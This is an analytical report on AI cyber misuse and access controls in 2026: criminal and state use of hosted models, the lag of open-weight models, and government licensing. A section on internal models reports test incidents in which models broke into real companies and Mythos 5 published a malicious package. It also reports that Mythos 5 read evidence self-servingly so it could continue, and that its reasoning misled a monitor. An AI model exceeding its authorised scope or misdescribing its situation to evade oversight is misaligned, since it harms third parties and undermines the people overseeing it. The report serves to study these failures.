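Nobody has measured how many attacks the programmes prevented. Anthropic gives one example, in which Mythos helped a member bank stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million after a criminal took over a customer's email account. The bank might have stopped the transfer without Mythos, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate. A patched flaw is even harder to count as a prevented attack, because attackers might never have found it.

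When Anthropic had more suitable applicants than places, it could have drawn lots among those of similar importance. It could then have compared those admitted with those left on the waiting list, looking at how quickly they repaired their software and how often intruders got in. It could still randomise the order in which it reports equally serious open-source flaws, since it can't report them all at once. Researchers could then see whether earlier reports lead to earlier installed patches and fewer attacks on the affected software. Data on installed patches could arrive within months, but serious attacks are rare enough that detecting an effect on them might take thousands of flaws and several years.

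## Where misuse has been observed and how soon substitutes appear

From December 2025 to August 2026, Anthropic caught spies, extortionists and propagandists using its ordinary hosted models, sometimes through access stolen from paying customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports no hacking with the more tightly guarded Fable and Mythos models. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because few people had access to Mythos, Fable was less than three months old, and a criminal running a downloaded model would not appear in Anthropic's records. Open-weight models were matching the best closed models' cyber skills after roughly four to seven months.

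### Hackers on hosted models

AI companies publish threat reports describing misuse that their investigators found and stopped. The five hacking cases below come from Anthropic's reports, and all involve hosted models.

In 2025 a criminal used Claude Code to automate nearly every part of a series of thefts. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), Claude looked for targets, collected passwords and broke into networks. It also chose which data to steal, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom amounts, and wrote the ransom notes.

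In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist used Claude in a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks. The campaign ran entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a hosted model and bill the key's owner. The activist found the keys with a home-made scanner that searched published software, and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the owners' own. Claude helped write an exploit for an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and built a searchable database that exposed people linked to a political movement.

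Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it, also took keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In one intrusion, they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login credentials from more than 40 companies in 34 hours.

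Anthropic links a fourth case to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and European government bodies and drone makers. When security software detected their malware, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer detected it. Microsoft published its own report on one of the group's methods in July 2026, which supports part of this account.

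The fifth group worked in Chinese, probably from Changsha, and included two undergraduates. It targeted about 50 organisations and had agents search around the clock for unknown flaws in network equipment. One search found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

Anthropic gets its leads from detection tools, staff, outside partners and public information, but it does not say which of these exposed each hacker. It banned the accounts it found and alerted authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. A banned hacker loses access to the model but keeps the stolen data and any way back into the victim's network.

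Anthropic judged that the model mostly added labour. None of the attacks depended on an entirely new technique, and people still chose the targets and decided how to make money, but individuals ran campaigns that would previously have needed a team. Anthropic could not compare these hackers with similar ones working without Claude, so its judgement is an informed opinion. It is more convincing for the lone activist than for the ShinyHunters affiliates, whose group was already known for large thefts.

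### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea's TraderTraitor (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, 2026). Futurism, a technology news site, reported that Binance's investigation found the hackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool.

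The tool belonged to Binance. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that this was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

If Segal is right, restricting the attackers' access to AI models would have done little to prevent the theft. Someone who hijacks a company's tool also gains its access to files and systems, and a provider checking identities would see only a legitimate customer. Binance could have reduced the danger by limiting what the tool could reach and requiring a person to approve its most sensitive actions.

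### The audiences of influence operations

Anthropic's 2026 report also describes nine influence operations, which are covert efforts to shape what people believe. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to six. Higher categories mean wider public exposure.

| Operation | What it produced | Reported reach | Category |
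|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-government campaign in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | Its own network of fake accounts and local influencers | 1 |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | 2 |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | No sign of reaching real communities | 2 |
| Iranian opposition network | Impersonation, videos and social media posts | Its own media and supporting accounts | 2 |
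| Fake news in Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Matching videos on several channels | 3 |
| Iranian state bodies | Campaign plans and posts in several languages | Sympathetic channels on several platforms | 3 |
| Campaign linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake accounts, reports and UN testimony | Several platforms, with no confirmed effect on policy | 3 |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Daily radio material | FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | 4 |
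| Staff and contractors for Russian state media | Articles and broadcast captions | From about 2,000 views of one post to live broadcasts | Not rated |

Producing the material was easy, but most of it drew little or no genuine response. The French agency published in about 20 languages and had more than 250 accounts commenting on its articles, yet Anthropic found no sign that the articles spread beyond the agency's own network. The operations with the widest reach already had a radio station or a state broadcaster. This fits the persuasion experiments, in which finding listeners was harder than persuading people who had already agreed to talk.

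A large audience also doesn't show what the AI added. The radio station in the Central African Republic had been running since 2017 with money from the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, and would presumably have broadcast similar material without Claude. Claude made the material cheaper to produce and helped hide its origin. Anthropic learned of this operation from researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, and of the Kenyan one from OpenAI.

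The ratings are low partly because of when Anthropic acted. A model provider can see people preparing material, so it may ban them before they find an audience. It cannot directly track their posts afterwards. Operations that Anthropic missed had more time to grow.

The numbers can be different when fraud targets people who are looking for conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that mixed real people with AI characters posing as human. Over two weeks in April 2026, 4,700 of these characters sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most about 94 per person. The studio got access to Claude through resellers.

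### Why the counts are not rates

Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules between March 2025 and March 2026. That number depends on how many people misused Claude and on how many of them Anthropic caught. No company has a comparable number for open-weight models.

Suppose 1,000 criminals use a hosted model and another 1,000 use a downloaded one. If the hosted model's provider catches 10% of its misusers, the public record will contain 100 cases involving the hosted model and none involving the downloaded one, although misuse is equally common with both. If the provider then doubles its detection rate, reported misuse doubles without any change in crime.

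Hosted misuse can also escape notice. Someone using a stolen key looks like its owner, and Anthropic has agreed not to store some customers' conversations. Anthropic chose its published cases because they were notable or new, so they don't represent ordinary misuse.

Some of the same people also used other models. The French-speaking activist had findings from several AI models cross-checked. Another case involved a platform for virologists in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. The platform used a more permissive competitor for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic could investigate the part that involved Claude, but was much less likely to see what the other model did.

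A better estimate would start with a random sample of break-ins. Investigators could use seized computers, malware and interviews to find out which models the attackers had used. They would miss some attackers who hid their tools well, but they would have a chance of finding open-weight models.

### Stolen keys, resellers and distillation

Criminals sell stolen API keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to people in blocked countries and replace each key when it stops working. Some resellers defraud their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold access to another model under the name "Claude", then stole its customers' own Claude logins.

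Bans often don't stop these networks for long. Anthropic closed the virology platform's accounts in May 2026, and the operator was back within days. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another pool.

The strongest models were harder to get. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It stole keys from one AI supplier, but Anthropic says the group tried more than a dozen ways to get the unreleased model and all of them failed. In another case, classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked a researcher's work on dangerous flu viruses, so the researcher used only the weakest models.

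Rival companies can also copy part of a model's ability through distillation, or training another model on its answers. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic says seven Chinese companies have secretly done it with Claude since February. It counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba and 23 million by Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days.

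These counts don't show how many months the companies saved. The companies also employ capable researchers, and Anthropic competes with them and favours restricting their access. But Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous cyber skills even when the copied answers contain little about cybersecurity. A rival could then still learn some of these skills if hacking questions were blocked.

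Restricting a model may still help. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy Fable's cyber skills but gave up when the safeguards made the answers less useful. It switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos, which the public could not use.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot of sending almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returning the answers as Kimi's. If this is true, some people who thought they were using a Chinese substitute were using Claude. Anyone testing Kimi should run the downloaded weights, because a test through Moonshot's service could partly measure Claude.

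### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding a closed model with the same score as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. In July 2026, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was further behind on simulated networks than on short tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2's cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

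*Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives later estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and separates the tests with public questions from those with private ones.

| Source | What it measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated networks | Almost 7 |
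| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 |

The difference between public and private test results suggests that some of these lag estimates are too short. Developers can train models on public questions, deliberately or by accident, and the models then score better on those questions than on new problems. Six months is a reasonable central estimate for cyber skills, but the true lag may be longer for tasks that don't resemble any public test.

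Sudden jumps also don't show up in a single average. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* placed Kimi K3 well below the newest closed models. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average on a simulated network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading US models. Four months later, Kimi K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges.

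Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about 15 cyber tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the existing trend. If closed models had stayed on that trend and open-weight models had trailed them by six months, an open-weight model would have matched Mythos after 13 months, in May 2027. Kimi matched it on network attacks in only seven months. Matching it at building exploits may take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that Kimi K3 had failed the hardest levels of exploit building in July.

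The first substitute for a restricted model can be another closed model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in the same month that Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, and both averaged 22 steps on AISI's simulated corporate network. But on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known browser flaws into attacks, Mythos took full control with 16 to 18 of 41 flaws and GPT-5.5 with only one or two, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*. The restriction therefore withheld a great deal of ability to build exploits, but very little extra ability to move through a weak network. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, name exploit building as one of Anthropic's primary reasons for the limited release.

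### Recognising a known flaw and finding a new one

Three security companies that sell tools for finding flaws in code tested whether public models could reproduce Mythos Preview's discoveries. They focused on the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and on one that let an outsider take full control of a machine running FreeBSD, a related operating system.

In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models only the relevant section of code, with some background. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. Only one worked out the whole OpenBSD flaw, although the instructions mentioned the kind of arithmetic behind it.

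Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) gave five models the whole file containing each of two flaws and ran each model eight times. None correctly identified either flaw. The models did much better when the testers pointed them to the right function, a small named section of the program.

Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* also started from the right file, but had the model divide it into pieces and sent a separate agent to examine each one.

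| Test | What the models received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The relevant code and hints | 8 of 8 models found it | 1 of 8 explained it fully |
| Semgrep | The right function | The three leading US models identified it | Mostly partial answers |
| Vidoc Security | The right file, which the model split up | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in every run | Opus in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
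| Semgrep | The right file, all at once | No correct answer | No correct answer |

The last two rows seem to conflict, since both tests included GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Semgrep marked more strictly on FreeBSD, where GPT-5.4 twice named the right function and part of the problem. Stricter marking can't explain the OpenBSD result, because Opus named the wrong function in all eight of Semgrep's runs but found the flaw in all three of Vidoc's. Dividing the file into pieces probably made the difference, so better software around a public model can replace some of a stronger model's ability.

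The substitute was only partial. On two harder flaws, in FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, both of Vidoc's models came close but didn't identify the mistake. Vidoc also knew in advance which file to open. It spent less than $30 per file, but searching a project of 10,000 files at that price could cost up to $300,000, and someone would then have to check everything the agents reported.

False alarms make an unaided search much harder. Fort gave six models the FreeBSD code from before and after its repair, running each model three times on each version. The models recognised the flaw in all 18 runs on the old code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. A model that flagged all code as dangerous would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the old code. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 500 false reports in a program with 10,000 functions.

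None of these experiments repeated Mythos's original task, which was to search a whole program for a flaw. Mythos also had help, because Anthropic used supporting software to rank files and run many attempts in parallel. Fort's company, AISLE, has better evidence from real searches. In comments on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort wrote that AISLE's system found six flaws in curl after Mythos had scanned it and found one. AISLE uses models from several companies. This shows that a good search system can find flaws that Mythos missed, though a fair comparison would give both the same budget and human help.

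An attacker who can't find software flaws unaided can still work backwards from a published repair, which only requires recognising the flaw it fixes. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox repairs into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Whom the delay affects

One reading of this evidence is that restricting access delays misuse by a useful number of months. The group that went looking for an unreleased Claude did not get it, and public models remained far behind Mythos at building exploits. Capable criminals would also face a delay of five to seven months if they had to wait for open weights.

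Restriction may instead mainly delay people who have no other route, as in Commey's model. A criminal can steal an access key or pay a reseller, but an honest maintainer won't, and a hospital's lawyers wouldn't allow it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that open models also help defenders stop later attacks. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, replies that a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

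The second reading fits ordinary hosted models better. They have so many customers that some will always leave a key exposed, and banned users return quickly. The first reading fits Mythos, at least for building exploits, because the thieves and resellers in Anthropic's cases reached only the company's weaker models. Even so, those months helped only where someone installed a patch in time.

The difference between the two kinds of access may shrink now that individual maintainers can apply to use Mythos-class models. Wider access means honest defenders wait less, but it also gives thieves more accounts to target.

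## Effects of models used only inside AI companies

In 2026, models used by their own developers affected people who had never used them. They broke into other organisations' systems, helped build their successors faster and found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. Anterola and colleagues, however, put the added harm from internal use near zero, partly because a model with no customers has no customer logins to steal and sell.

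### Four break-ins during tests

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its records for cyber tests in which Claude had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company checked 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, involving six runs. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in records the first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

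All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag tasks that Irregular had built around fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The models also ran without the usual cyber safeguards, because the tests were meant to measure what they could do.

| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after its intended target became unreachable | Tried eight times to abandon the task |
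| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised in all four runs that the company was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used one firm's leaked credentials to enter its database | Ran out of time while preparing another package |
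| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |

Mythos 5 went furthest. It had read that employees of the fictional company would install a certain Python package, which didn't exist, so it set out to publish one under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It needed an email address to open an account, and it looked for cryptocurrency to buy a phone number it could use to sign up for one. It eventually found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked and published the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed it belonged to security firms that check new packages. The harm could easily have been worse if other users had installed it.

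The first two victims Anthropic reached hadn't noticed the intrusions. Other developers may have caused similar break-ins that went undetected because neither the victim nor the tester was looking.

### What connection, instructions and monitoring contributed

All four break-ins required the open connection, and Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented them. The mistake was in a contractor's test environment, so keeping the model internal depended partly on another company's network. Meta had a similar accident with a model in development after an independent testing company misconfigured a test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu. Google also confirmed a case, which The Indian Express reported in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout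 by Google's AI*.

Cutting off a model's internet connection doesn't always contain it, because OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown flaw. Some tests also need the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took actions that nobody had authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions in its cyber tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to put malicious code into an open-source project (Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)). Most were by Mythos 5, and two involved GPT-5.6 Sol.

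Anthropic's instructions made the accidents more likely. They wrongly said there was no internet access and didn't specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic later restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded incident and added a reminder that only the named machines were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three turns since reading it. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Clearer instructions would probably have helped, but one sentence at the start of a run lasting ten hours or more might not have been enough.

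Evidence that the systems were real had little effect on what Mythos 5 did. Adding such evidence at one point in the recording raised from about 11% to 88% the share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit message that the machine was on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route to upload the package.

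Better monitoring could have ended the attacks early. Nobody was watching these tests live, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. When Anthropic later ran its monitoring system for catastrophic sabotage and recklessness on the Mythos 5 recording, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5's written reasoning repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, and the monitor treated that description as true. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions.

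Anthropic has since built monitors that can block such behaviour as it happens. They catch these incidents reliably, but this is a limited test because Anthropic built them after it knew what had gone wrong.

Anthropic tested the classifiers on the public model, Fable 5, against three incidents, and they would have blocked all three. They triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, before the model had attacked anyone. A member of the public would therefore have found it very hard to launch these attacks through Fable. Anthropic's own tests ran for 10 to 34 hours, so in this respect the model was less restricted inside the company than outside it.

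### The model's own part in the accidents

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to training failures. The models had written that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic assumed they believed this. By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on the models' own accounts.

In one test, separate copies of Mythos 5 looked at the incident's computer outputs one at a time and judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified them as real only about 1% of the time. Anthropic concluded, partly from this test, that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

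When Anthropic reran the research model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped in only about 5.5% of cases, which makes the original stop less reassuring.

In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The program running the simulation tried to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures don't predict how often the models would behave this way in normal use. The differences between the models do suggest that training affects how often they take such actions.

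Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic chose the other version because staff found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake. Nearly everything known about the incidents comes from Anthropic, but METR has agreed to investigate them independently.

### Why access limits do little about accidents

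Nobody involved in these tests wanted to harm the companies that the models attacked, so an identity check would have approved the testers and banning criminals' accounts would have made no difference. Access limits work mainly against misuse by people, because they keep a dangerous model away from those who would use it to do harm. Preventing accidents depends more on what a model can reach, how it behaves when it gets stuck and how quickly somebody can stop it.

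Some controls, such as Fable's classifiers, help with both problems. Having fewer users should also reduce accidents, since each run is another chance for something to go wrong. But a company can run a model a huge number of times without any customers, as the 481 million records in Anthropic's search suggest.

### OpenAI's pauses and staged review

OpenAI admitted in August that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the Hugging Face hack (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). That month it also disclosed that it had paused AI training for two weeks. It then introduced rules under which monitoring tools must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the run if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false (Fortune (2026)).

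A response within an hour would probably have been fast enough to stop Mythos 5 before it published the package. It reached the internet at about the 30th of its 1,881 actions and published the package at around the 1,400th. If the actions were evenly spaced, more than seven hours passed between the two, even if this was the shortest of the runs. But a fast response depends on the monitor raising an alarm, and Anthropic's monitor probably would not have raised one.

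In September an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the changes that followed. Training of the most advanced models now runs without a live internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test whether the barriers hold. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem.

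OpenAI also reviews a model before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The first review is important because staff may connect the model to company files, code and other tools that it didn't have during research. In May, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applied its risk assessment to models released outside the company, but to internal models only in some cases. OpenAI's separate *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development, but only for models that reached its highest danger level, "Critical".

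During the pause, OpenAI also proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* acknowledges that matching the rigor of those industries is still an aspiration.

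### Faster research and who benefits

An unreleased model can also affect outsiders by speeding up the development of later models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on tasks with clear goals about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

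The estimate is based mainly on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's models have improved on it 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. Other changes probably also contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

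Readers can't check most of the key evidence. Anthropic removed more than half of the information METR found most informative, saying it could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. A detailed account of how AI speeds up research would plausibly help a rival, but it would also help outsiders judge how quickly the risks are growing. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research (METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)).

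Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic may never release but that its staff use heavily, along with Mythos 5, for coding, agentic work and generating data. The company benefits first, through faster research. Customers benefit later if the company sells them a better model, and rivals without a similar tool fall further behind.

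Estimates that open-weight substitutes appear four to seven months after a closed model also leave out any time the developer used the closed model internally before releasing it. If that was three months, the real gap is seven to ten months.

Outsiders can also benefit when a company publishes what an internal model produces. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to prove an open conjecture and published the proof, other mathematicians could study and build on it without access to the model. But they couldn't use the model on their own problems, so the company would decide which problems it is used for.

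### Cryptographic weaknesses kept secret

Publishing a result is harder when it could help an attacker. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. They are in the underlying mathematics, so repairing one program won't remove them. Organisations can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics and is designed to resist future quantum computers. The findings don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography.

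The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings, named no affected algorithm and withheld their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies said in a joint warning on 2 December that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. But one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own notice the same day.

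Delay helps because people can use a published attack long before everyone has replaced the affected cryptography. Commey's formula for a defenders' head start gives a rough idea of who benefits. Suppose attackers would take a year on average to find the same weakness, and it stays secret until then. An organisation that needs six months on average to switch to new cryptography has a 67% chance of finishing first (2 ÷ (2 + 1)), while one that needs three years has a 25% chance. These numbers are invented, but delay clearly helps fast-moving organisations most. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

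The delay also does harm. An organisation that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't easily decide which systems to replace first. Bitcoin users, for example, don't know whether the elliptic-curve mathematics behind its signatures is affected. Secrecy also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded and can decrypt later.

Outside cryptographers can't examine the methods or build on them either. In July, Anthropic had published attacks that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES, because neither affected a system in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought the move to post-quantum methods was an ideal time for such an AI capability to be public, because failed attacks give people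 more confidence in the new methods. Secret attacks can give that confidence only to the small group that knows about them.

Telling one government first also gives it an advantage over others. The NSA protects American systems but also collects foreign communications, so it could exploit an unpublished weakness. There is no public evidence that it has used these findings. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency also examined the discovery after a US briefing and confirmed that it was new and valid.

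Withholding the methods seems right while so many systems remain exposed. The case for withholding the algorithms' names will weaken as migration proceeds, because those who haven't migrated will need to know how urgently to act. The companies can't count on the secret lasting, since two of them found such weaknesses independently and other laboratories are improving quickly.

### Whether to keep the strongest models internal

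Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

There is a good case for keeping a model inside the company. Outsiders can't jailbreak a model they can't reach, and the company has far fewer accounts to protect. It can also shut down every copy. The cryptographic findings strengthen this case, because a public model with the same ability would need safeguards that almost never failed. Some people want companies to offer the model's benefits through products for science, mathematics and business, much as Claude Security does with Mythos 5.

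Anthropic replied to Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models. Anthropic earns money from releases, so it has a reason to resist an internal-only rule, but the accidents support its point. An unreleased model was the main driver of the Hugging Face hack, and another broke into a company during Anthropic's tests. METR has also found gaps in how AI companies monitor the agents they run internally.

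Keeping a model internal can also make its faults harder to find, because fewer outsiders test it. Mills reports that some employees fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. The same concern applies to internal reviews whose findings no outsider sees. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

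Some insiders want companies to stop training new models. Unlike a rule that keeps new models internal, this would prevent accidents with stronger models, but it would also give up their benefits and do little to slow a rival that kept training. If companies do keep their strongest models internal, those models need at least as much containment and monitoring as the ones they sell, because the internal models are more capable and may run without the public safeguards.

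## Government control over who may use a model

Until June 2026, AI companies mostly decided who could use their strongest models. That month the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models from every customer and asked OpenAI to start its next release with only about 20 organisations. Officials wanted to keep dangerous cyber skills away from hostile governments, but they also shut out defenders in allied countries and explained little about how they chose who got access.

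### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber skills and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models cross it. The agencies also had to work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days, and the two then choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

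The order's 30 days for federal vetting end when the developer releases the model to the trusted partners. The public gets access after them, possibly much later. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) instead describes the vetting as a review of up to a month before public release.

Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Another provision set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how software flaws are found and fixes are distributed. Fixing flaws was already the bottleneck for Anthropic's Glasswing programme, so an effective clearinghouse might help defenders more than early access to another model.

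The government can't use the order's section on frontier models as authority for mandatory licensing, but ten days later it required a licence under a different law.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing members on 9 June. Three days later, it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordering it not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence and threatening civil and criminal penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

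The order covered "deemed exports", in which someone shares controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States. It therefore applied to a Canadian engineer working in Seattle, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an account by the law firm Spencer Fane. The company had no reliable way to check nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

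Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specifics.

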